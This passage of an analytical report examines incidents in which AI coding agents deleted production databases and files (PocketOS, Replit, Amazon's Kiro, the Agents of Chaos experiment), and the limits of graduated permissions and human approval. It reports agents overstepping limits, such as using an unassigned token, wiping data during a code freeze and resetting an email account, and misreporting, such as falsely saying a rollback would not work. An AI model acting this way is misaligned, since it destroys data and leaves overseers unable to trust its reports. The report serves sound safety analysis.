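Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says that the developer gave the model access to production, which is true in effect but makes an oversight sound deliberate. *Empty Pockets*, from the programming-disasters website The Daily WTF, treats the poorly supervised agent as only one cause of the failure. Crane, by contrast, blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and says little about his own company's choices. He had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote, which gave him another reason to be careful about what he admitted.

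Early reports can also overstate the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". This matches Crane's first post but does not reflect the later recovery, so a researcher who relied on the entry alone would count a temporary loss as permanent.

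### What Railway changed

Railway changed its API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. It also delayed the deletion of backups. If these rules had applied on 24 April, PocketOS could probably have restored its data the same day, regardless of the token's permissions or the model's reasoning. Railway made the change within days, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

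Railway promised only to take another look at the token page. Customers' own controls were also limited. A Railway feature called Guardrails let administrators block only two actions by other members of their team, both related to making services publicly reachable, so it could not block deletions.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a separate Railway service built for them. Customers log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach, and the service issues short-lived tokens instead of leaving long-lived ones in files. It also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools, and he claims that as a result "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim goes too far, because the limit rules out some harmful actions but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

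The 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within that time. It also protects only the volume, so an agent that empties the database but leaves the volume in place would not trigger the delay.

### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents the reply as the agent's testimony, and both his title and Live Science's headline feature it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* was more cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot.

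A language model answers a question like this as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It can build a convincing explanation from the rules, the commands and an upset customer's question in that conversation, without any access to the process that led to the deletion. Even the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts can be unreliable, and an explanation written afterwards, in reply to an accusation, is less reliable still.

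The agent's logs would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked for a deletion, so those parts of the reply can be checked. But the model also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Reasoning text from before the command might support this, but Crane did not publish any. Clearer labels might have prevented the error if the agent mistook the volume for a staging one, but not if it never considered whether it was. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the production volume's identifier, though that would be a better clue than the reply.

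The reply is also misleading about the rules. According to the reply, one of the rules the agent broke prohibited destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. But a request to delete a storage volume is not a git command, and the rule did not mention storage. Anyone who trusted the reply would wrongly conclude that this rule clearly prohibited the deletion.

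Crane's excerpt from the reply lists only the agent's own mistakes. It leaves out the token's permissions, the lack of an undo option and the state of the backups. PocketOS and Railway could do something about all three, and the evidence for them comes from records rather than from the model.

### Faults in agent software more generally

One well-documented case cannot show which engineering faults are common. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined faults in the software that developers build agents from. The researchers selected 40 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. After filtering, partly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, they had 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes. They drew a random sample of 385 that kept the proportions of different kinds of project. Two of the researchers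 read all 385 and sorted them by type of fault, visible symptom and root cause.

They found 34 types of fault in four broad areas:

- **Infrastructure and reliability (155 faults).** Examples are incompatible versions of other software and poor handling of errors.
- **Reasoning and control (86).** These include wrong settings for the model and loops that fail to stop.
- **Context and memory (67).** Most involve software that misreads its inputs.
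- **Tools and outside services (62).** Here an agent calls a tool incorrectly or cannot reach a service.

The root causes were mostly familiar to software engineers. Mismatched data formats accounted for 28.0 per cent, often because a model's loosely structured output went to a program that expected a strict format. Changes in software that a project relied on accounted for 21.9 per cent, difficulty tracking an agent's state for 14.1 per cent, and changes in model interfaces for 11.6 per cent.

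Credential misconfiguration caused only five faults, or 1.4 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure the danger of exposed tokens. In Shah and colleagues' example, an agent failed because a key was missing. A programmer notices a missing key as soon as the software fails to run, but a token with too many rights produces no error until someone misuses it. PocketOS's token worked for domain changes, so nobody had a reason to file a bug report about it. The researchers also filtered out user mistakes such as incorrect set-up, which removed many of the decisions that deployers make. Their sample can't show how often broad tokens or poor backups lead to harm.

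The study is more informative about agent developers. Forty-seven faults concerned how software handles failures, including cases where it hides an error and carries on. In one project, the program did not report errors that occurred when deleting from a database. An agent that receives no error message has little reason to change course, and its supervisors may also believe the step succeeded.

Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8 per cent said that the classification covered the faults they had met. This supports the categories but not the share of faults reported for each. The projects were all public and written in Python, so companies' private systems may fail differently, and bug reports sometimes contain guesses about causes. The four areas add up to 370 faults and the root causes to 361, both short of the full sample, and the percentages for root causes are shares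 of the 361.

### Similar deletions later in 2026

Agents continued to delete data by other routes after Railway made its changes. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a hobby website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands without supervision. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. Prisma clears a disposable "shadow" database and then rebuilds the structure there. The agent entered the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables.

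In this case, the agent caused a deletion without using a command with "delete" in its name. Neither a ban on obvious deletion commands nor a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would have prevented the deletion, but a separate test database or read-only access to the live one would have. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

In September an agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analysed stock options. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one, for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Other developers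 criticised the owner for having no remote backup. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude Code, but describes the event as alleged.

Two other users lost less because they had copies. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that a developer switched off Claude Code's permission checks so that it could work for hours without him, and it wiped his computer's system drive. He recovered about 98 per cent of the data from daily backups. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, which he recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service. When he protested, Claude blamed its own "carelessness"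 but did not explain what had gone wrong.

The role of AI is disputed in a case from Sweden. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports claims by sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production company's server erased a finished season of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the company has to edit the season again and TV4 has postponed it to 2027. A working backup would have saved most of that effort, whether or not an agent deleted the files.

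Most of these cases involve Claude models. Without figures on how much people use each model for such work, this is not evidence that Claude deletes data more often than its competitors. Several reports also rely on one user's social media post.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a broader count by the security company Cyera, identifies 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, Cyera looked at 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and ran a dangerous command without asking first.

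Cyera's figures show that the PocketOS deletion was far from unique, but the company sells products that protect data from such agents, and dramatic deletions are more likely to become public than minor ones. The figures do not show how many agents have similar access and never delete anything important, and they end too early to show whether deletions became rarer after April.

### Which precautions were already standard

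Most of the precautions that PocketOS and Railway lacked are older than AI agents. Engineers have long known to follow least privilege and to keep powerful tokens out of ordinary files, where a thief or malicious software can find them. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed to the "3-2-1" rule for backups: three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another location. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, notes that GitHub makes users retype a project's name before deleting it, and says such checks have been standard for more than 15 years.

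Railway's dashboard is better evidence of what the industry normally does than a forum comment and a blog, which are both weak sources. Railway knew that customers delete data by mistake and had already built a confirmation step and a 48-hour undo into the dashboard, but it did not extend these protections to the API.

Both companies were careless in the ordinary sense of the word, though not necessarily in the legal sense. PocketOS kept an account-wide token in a file without finding out what the token could do, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway left its most destructive commands without a protection that it offered elsewhere. Neither was necessarily more careless than its competitors. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes the tools involved as standard, which suggests that other companies were running the same risk.

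Other precautions became necessary, or much more important, because agents work differently from people. A programmer without the right password will usually ask a colleague for it. The agent at PocketOS searched the computer's files instead, and gained access through a forgotten token that nobody had given it. A deployer therefore has to consider every credential an agent can read, including those unrelated to its task. It is safer to run the agent on a separate machine, or under an account that cannot open the files containing unrelated credentials, than to tell it not to use them.

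Typed confirmations also lose much of their value when an agent is doing the typing. Retyping a project's name makes a person stop and read it, but an agent can produce the name as easily as any other text. Crane and Rentier Digital both conclude that confirmation has to come from outside the agent's session, for example through a message to a person's phone.

Environment names also offer less protection when an agent does the work. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows the difference between "production" and "staging" even when an API treats them alike, while an agent may not apply that knowledge. People confuse the two as well, but a company that has relied on its engineers' knowledge now needs technical barriers between them. The speed of agents makes this more urgent, because nobody can read and stop a command that finishes in nine seconds. A supervisor watching the screen is therefore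 a poor substitute for a barrier or a way to undo the command.

The later cases do not fully support another of Abdelwahab's claims, that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going and may make things worse. Agents may often keep going after an error, but the one that wiped the hobby website stopped work and told the developer what it had done, and Claude told Baude that his files were missing before he had noticed.

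According to Abdelwahab, many of Railway's customers now come to it through an agent and have less experience than the engineers the company designed its platform for. They are less likely to know that Railway has several kinds of token or that a backup can disappear with the original, so they are more likely to accept the platform's defaults.

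## Permissions with no level between full access and none

Platform defaults often give an agent either every right in an account or none. An agent without rights is of little use, so a company has a strong reason to grant them all and rely on written instructions to keep the agent away from live data. The alternative is graduated permissions, which tighten with the possible harm of an action and include levels between full freedom and approval of every step.

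### Where an agent's rights come from

Many agents inherit the rights of the person who runs them. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop usually works under the programmer's account, so the operating system treats its commands as the programmer's own. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes this default in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant. When OpenClaw runs on someone's own computer, it can use all the files, credentials and services there.

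In cloud systems, an agent often works under a role, which is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An agent using an engineer's role can do whatever the engineer can. But companies design these roles for people. They may let an engineer delete a live system because they expect her to do so once a year, after asking a colleague. An agent with the same role can also delete the system, and the role doesn't limit how often it does so or require it to ask first.

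Other rights come with a token, and anyone who holds the token has them, as PocketOS found. A deployer can also set rights for a single task. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user granting an agent on a separate machine read-only access to a Google calendar. Setting rights by task comes closest to least privilege, but someone has to know beforehand what the task will need.

An agent can hold rights from several of these sources at once. If it has read-only access to a calendar but runs under an account whose folders contain a powerful token, it can do whatever the token allows.

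### Replit: a code freeze without a lock

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit. Replit users describe what they want in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs the code. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

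Software companies can enforce a freeze by setting their release system to reject changes, but Replit did not offer this. Lemkin could only tell the agent about the freeze in the same chat where he asked for new features. The app used one database for both testing and live data, which he had not realised, so an agent with enough access to test the app could also delete its records. His only options were to use the agent with full access or stop using it.

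The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work. Lemkin believed it and nearly lost the data, but he tried the rollback anyway and recovered it. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks.

Within days Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced several changes:

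- **Separate databases.** Replit began to give each app one database for development and another for production, and by default it restricted the agent to the first. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was still in a test phase and would reach all users within weeks. Replit now runs the two on different infrastructure.
- **Easier recovery.** SaaStr reports a one-click restore and says that the agent can now consult Replit's documentation. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* states that the saved copies include connected databases as well as code.
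- **A planning mode.** Users can discuss changes with the agent while it has read-only access. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, confirms that Replit later released this mode.

Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. That claim is reasonable for an agent confined to the development database, because the limit doesn't depend on what the model writes. The planning mode is weaker as a replacement for a freeze, because it stops changes only while the user stays in it. A freeze has to hold in every mode until someone with authority lifts it. SaaStr doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

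Wang and colleagues explain why warnings like Lemkin's often fail. A prohibition typed into a prompt reaches the agent through the same channel as the task and has the same priority, so the agent may put the task first.

Instructions and training can still influence an agent's behaviour. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher tried to persuade an agent called Jarvis to change a bank account number by editing stored emails directly. Jarvis could reach the files because it shared storage with the mail server, but it repeatedly declined and kept to the approved interface. In another test, a researcher separately asked two agents with the same owner and the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. One refused and the other complied. A deployer therefore can't rely on a limit that may hold for one agent and fail for another built on the same model.

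### Kiro: an engineer's rights without a second approval

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, broke down in mainland China after engineers let Kiro change it. The Financial Times reported the event in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The table draws on Amazon's statements and on The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's account.

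| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers needed no second approval, although AWS normally required one | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users configure what it can do |
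| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
| Other cases | A second incident in recent months involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The dispute over the second incident is partly about where it happened. GeekWire reports that an AWS spokesperson later said it occurred elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper had already reported Amazon's position that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

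Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as blaming "user error, not AI error". Amazon's account and the one it disputes both describe access that was too broad, and a narrower role would probably have prevented the outage whichever account is right about the rest. They disagree about whether the agent made a difference. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But the role only made deletion possible, and Amazon does not address why Kiro chose to delete it. An engineer with a small fault to repair might never have considered deleting the whole environment.

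The phrase "user error" also leaves open whose error it was. If the engineer had more access than expected, whoever set up the role may have made the mistake. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, a remedy aimed at the organisation as well as the individual. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", but the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon also has a stake in how the outages are explained, because it sells Kiro and was pressing its own staff to use it.

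Neither side has explained what happened to Kiro's default request for authorisation. The engineer may have approved it without seeing that the plan involved a deletion, in which case a clearer request would help. Or someone may have switched the request off, in which case a setting that individual engineers can't change would help.

Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro's inherited access also undermined two-person approval, which assumes that one person proposes a change and another checks it. Kiro took the engineer's place in that process, although the engineer was no longer making the decision. This reading of the newspaper's account is persuasive, but it adds no independent evidence because it relies on a repository entry compiled from media reports.

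The argument resumed in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference had disappeared before staff met to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. It added that its systems had allowed an engineering team's mistake to have "broader impact than it should have". A limit on how much one change can affect works whether a person or an agent makes the change.

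### An agent with a drastic option but no mild one

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment that placed few limits on AI agents. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, each with its own storage. The agents communicated by email and Discord, a chat service. They had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose trained parameters are public, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

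Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents, and many tried to break them. The paper presents eleven cases of failure along with several attacks that did not work. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not estimate how often each would occur.

In the first case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which someone else owned, and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. She then asked it to delete the email, but it couldn't, because nobody had set up a tool for deleting emails. She rejected the partial solutions Ash suggested, and it then found that it could reset the whole email account. It called this the "nuclear" option and asked her to confirm. She approved twice, and Ash wiped its local email set-up.

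The reset cut Ash off from its email, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. The reset also failed to protect the secret. Ash reported that it had deleted the password, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The paper later overstates the damage as the loss of the owner's "entire mail server".

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reset to a lack of common sense, because Ash could have asked the researcher to change her password. The permissions were also badly matched to the job. Ash could disable its email but had no tool for deleting a single message, and nobody would have chosen that arrangement deliberately. A delete button with a recycle bin would have let Ash respond proportionately. A lock on the account settings would have blocked the reset even if the researcher had kept pressing for it.

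Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, but the researcher who approved it had no authority over the account and lost nothing when the account stopped working. An approval step protects the owner only if the system can identify the owner and sends them the request. OpenClaw names the owner in the agent's instructions, but according to Shapira and colleagues, the model cannot verify that a message comes from that person.

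### Sorting actions by possible harm

A graduated scheme needs a way to separate minor actions from serious ones. Deployers can judge an action by three properties:

- **Reversibility.** Can someone restore the earlier state, how quickly, and from what? Wang and colleagues stress that undoing an action depends on what the action leaves intact, so a deletion that also removes the backups may be permanent. Some losses remain even after a repair, such as the hours for which a service was down.
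- **Reach.** How much can one action change? It may alter one record or a whole table, or spend ten dollars or ten thousand.
- **Who is affected.** The harm may fall on the user, on colleagues, on customers or on strangers. Wang and colleagues cite an agent that explored a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. It could not give the person their place back.

The most serious of these properties should determine the level of control. If a deployer averaged them, an action that does permanent damage could get weaker controls because its reach is small. For example, deleting the only copy of a customer's medical record affects just one record, but nobody can restore it.

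The invented online shop could apply the scheme to its coding agent as follows.

| Action | Why it belongs there | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the server log | Changes nothing, and the data stays inside the shop | The agent proceeds and the system records it |
| Edit a settings file in staging | Easy to undo and affects only programmers | The system saves a copy first |
| Change the layout of a live product page | Easy to undo, but customers see it | The system limits the size of the change and alerts someone who can undo it |
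| Delete old orders from production | Permanent and affects customers | The person responsible for the orders approves it outside the agent's session |
| Delete the backups | No task requires it | The agent has no right to do it |

The shop should enforce these levels through its token rights and database settings. If it only pasted the table into the agent's prompt, it would have the same problem Lemkin had. Dayos uses a coarser version of these levels, sorting its IT requests into automatic, approved and forbidden ones.

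Reading needs more care than the first row suggests. Reading data changes nothing by itself, but nobody can take back private data once an agent has sent it to an outsider. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The export required no approval. The shop could let its agent read customer records freely but require approval before any leave its systems.

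Suppose the shop's agent takes 100 actions in a week. Seventy are reads, 24 are changes in staging, 5 are reversible changes in production and 1 is an irreversible change in production. The shop could set its approval rule in three ways.

| Rule | Approval requests | Actions that proceed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | None |
| Approve all production changes | 6 | 70 reads and 24 staging changes |
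| Approve only irreversible actions | 1 | 70 reads, 24 staging changes and 5 production changes |

If each request takes a minute to check, a careful person would spend an hour and 40 minutes a week on approvals under the first rule, 6 minutes under the second and 1 minute under the third. All three rules require a person to approve the irreversible action, but under the first that request is one of 100, and people who are asked so often tend to approve without checking.

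The third rule takes the least time, but it works only if the shop has correctly labelled the dangerous action as irreversible. The second rule depends only on whether a command will reach production, which the system can check from the address, so it still catches a mislabelled action that the third would let through. Five extra requests a week are a small burden for a shop that is unsure of its labels. A company whose agents make thousands of tested, reversible production changes a day might reasonably choose the third.

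### What autonomy scales leave undecided

Researchers have published several scales of agent autonomy that a deployer might hope to use as a permission scheme. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mirsky's scale, which Shapira and colleagues summarise, runs from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

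Some products have their own permission levels. Continue.dev, a coding assistant, offers a chat mode with no tools, a plan mode with read-only tools, and an agent mode with every tool. Its head of developer experience calls plan mode a middle ground in HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*.

| Scale | What it grades | What the deployer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
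| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's part in the work | Which actions need approval and which systems the agent can reach |
| Mirsky's L0 to L5 | How independently the agent works and whether it recognises its limits | Which rights suit each level, and what happens if the agent misjudges its limits |
| Continue.dev's modes | The tools available | How to treat different changes once the agent has every tool |

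None of the three assigns a level to each action. In the invented week at the shop, the programmer would be an observer when the agent read a log and an approver when it tried to delete orders. A single level for the whole agent would be too strict for reading the log or too loose for deleting orders.

A single label can also hide a mismatch between what an agent is allowed to do and what it can do reliably. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents took actions suited to L4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had an understanding closer to L2. The researchers treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a deployer should not assume that an agent with wide permissions is competent.

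### Evidence from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University provide the broadest evidence for levels between full access and none. They began with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They checked the source reports and excluded 255 records in which the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure lay outside the interaction between the agent and people.

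To see what the search had missed, they also checked a random sample of 280 of the remaining 2,775 records and found 23 that qualified. If that sample is typical, the repositories contain about 230 more relevant incidents, equal to a third of the number the study analysed. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

Two of the researchers developed those categories by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouping the descriptions. They revised the groups more than sixteen times with the rest of the team. The two then coded 139 incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. They scored 0.95 for the level of autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure. They divided the other incidents between them.

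The study classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or observed. One incident could involve several of the 12 types of failure.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
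| Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Authority extends beyond its original purpose | 16 | 28 |
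| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

The same type of failure took different forms at low and high autonomy. A low-autonomy agent that exceeded its task might produce an unwanted picture. OpenAI's Operator, a high-autonomy agent, was asked to find cheap eggs and bought a dozen for about $31 on a journalist's card. A search-only setting, which lets an agent report what it finds but not act on it, is a level between full access and none. Wang and colleagues point out that the same request would have returned a list if Operator had been limited in this way.

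They argue for intermediate controls because users need to be able to limit an agent before it acts, stop it while it is acting, and reverse the result. The products in the incidents they describe made it easy to give an agent authority but offered few ways to limit it. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company switched off the whole feature. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete messages from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

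Wang and colleagues don't consider approval requests enough alone. An agent can skip an approval step, the one action that matters can lack such a step, or the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was meant to be asked. Reducing autonomy doesn't fully solve the problem either, because every type of failure also occurred when people took part in each step.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues define "agent" so broadly that their low-autonomy cases include chatbots that invented newspaper articles and a smart speaker that played loud music at night. Comparing these with coding agents is little help in predicting what would happen if a company reduced the autonomy of one coding agent. They also built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that researchers who started with more autonomous agents might have divided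 the failures differently.

Some of the differences between the two autonomy levels may also reflect newer products rather than greater autonomy, because the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Both levels are broad. High autonomy includes cases where the user approves a plan before the agent starts and cases where the user sees only a summary afterwards, although only in the first could the user have prevented the harm. Designers of graduated permissions most need to understand distinctions like this.

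Most importantly, Wang and colleagues did not test any graduated scheme. In the incidents they describe, people lacked a way to limit, stop or reverse an agent, and in some cases, such as the eggs, it is easy to see which limit would have helped. But the incidents do not show how many failures such limits would prevent across many deployments, or what new problems the limits would cause.

### The costs of graduated permissions

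To sort the agent's actions, somebody must list what it can do, test whether the undo functions work and repeat the exercise when a tool changes. Shapira and colleagues found even a basic set-up messy. Their agents often got stuck, and people had to install missing software by hand. Ash had no tool for deleting emails because its set-up was incomplete. A scheme with more levels gives people more chances to leave such a gap.

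Gaps between permission levels are risky because an agent that is blocked from one action may try another, as the agent at PocketOS did. A deployer who removes a permission should therefore also block more drastic ways to reach the same goal and, if the goal is legitimate, provide a safe way to reach it.

The command line makes sorting especially difficult because the same tool can read a file, send an email or erase a disk. A filter in the harness can miss a dangerous command, so it is more reliable to set limits where the command takes effect, for example by giving the agent a database account that cannot delete tables. But this takes separate work for every system the agent can reach.

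Even careful people will put some actions at the wrong permission level. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a user's agent in Google's Antigravity was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Most people would have labelled "clear temporary files" as harmless, but that label describes only the action's purpose, and the damage depended on the command and the folder it was applied to.

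Small error rates also add up. Suppose a company requires approval only for irreversible actions. If its agents attempt 1,000 of these a year and 2 per cent are wrongly labelled as reversible, 20 would go ahead without review. The company could label every doubtful action as irreversible, but it would then have more requests to review and would lose part of the benefit of having levels.

Labeling actions one by one also fails when the harm comes from a sequence of them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher with no authority over Ash claimed to have an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him. He then asked for the text, and Ash gave him the contents of nine unrelated emails. A scheme that classed reading and replying as routine would have allowed each step, even though the steps together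 gave an outsider private correspondence.

Deployers can respond by limiting how much an agent does in total and which actions it can combine. If a shop's agent may change 50 customer records at a time without approval, it can change 2,000 records in 40 batches, so the shop also needs a daily limit. Once the agent has read customer data, the shop could also block it from sending messages outside the company until a person approves. Both measures require the system to track what the agent has already done.

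That record has to cover all the agents that work together. One agent might read the customer data and pass it to a second, which is still allowed to send messages outside. Limiting each agent separately would not prevent this, so the shop would have to track where the data went as well as which agent had read it.

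## Why human approval often fails as a safeguard

Permission schemes usually require a person to approve the riskiest actions. When the agent proposes one, the harness pauses, asks someone to approve it, and runs it only if they agree. Approval works as a safeguard only if that person has time to check the request, information about what the action will do, the competence to judge it and real power to refuse.

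A person can read an approval request carefully and still approve a harmful command. Suppose the harness at the shop had asked the programmer to approve the command that replaced the orders with sample data. The programmer wanted a repair of that kind, and the command was routine in staging. The production address was in the settings file rather than in the command, so the programmer could have read the whole request without learning that the command would run in production.

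### How often people agree

People who get frequent permission requests tend to grant them without checking, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of requests. The figures below come from two 2026 Anthropic publications, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August).

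| Measure | Sample | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | Claude Code users, number not given | 97% | August |
| Plans that users reject | Claude Code users, number not given | 39% | August |
| Users who have written a rule letting some commands run without a request | Active command-line users, June 2026 | 49.5% | August |
| Sessions that start with permission checks switched off | Interactive sessions, number not given | 25% | August |
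| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | Users who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | February |
| Turns that users interrupt | Users who joined after 19 September 2025 | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | February |

A 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 3 requests in every 100 were bad and users refused exactly those, the rate would be the same. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they don't agree to everything, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

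To measure how closely people check permission requests, researchers need requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

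The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because roughly 83 per cent approved it even early on. Low stakes may be part of the explanation, since the testers were not working on their own code. A programmer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully.

Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode". In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. In the study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands shown to the testers.

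Many users had already reduced the number of approval requests by adding rules to their settings. Some of these rules, for example, let the agent run any Python program, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing every command. A user who writes such a rule to avoid interruptions during routine work also removes the request that would have come before a dangerous command.

The change with experience is harder to interpret. Users in the February study had joined after 19 September, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

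Anthropic suggests that experienced users, instead of approving each step, let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, but it is weak evidence of safety because most of the reasons for interrupting have to do with getting the work done. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

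### Requests that leave out the consequences

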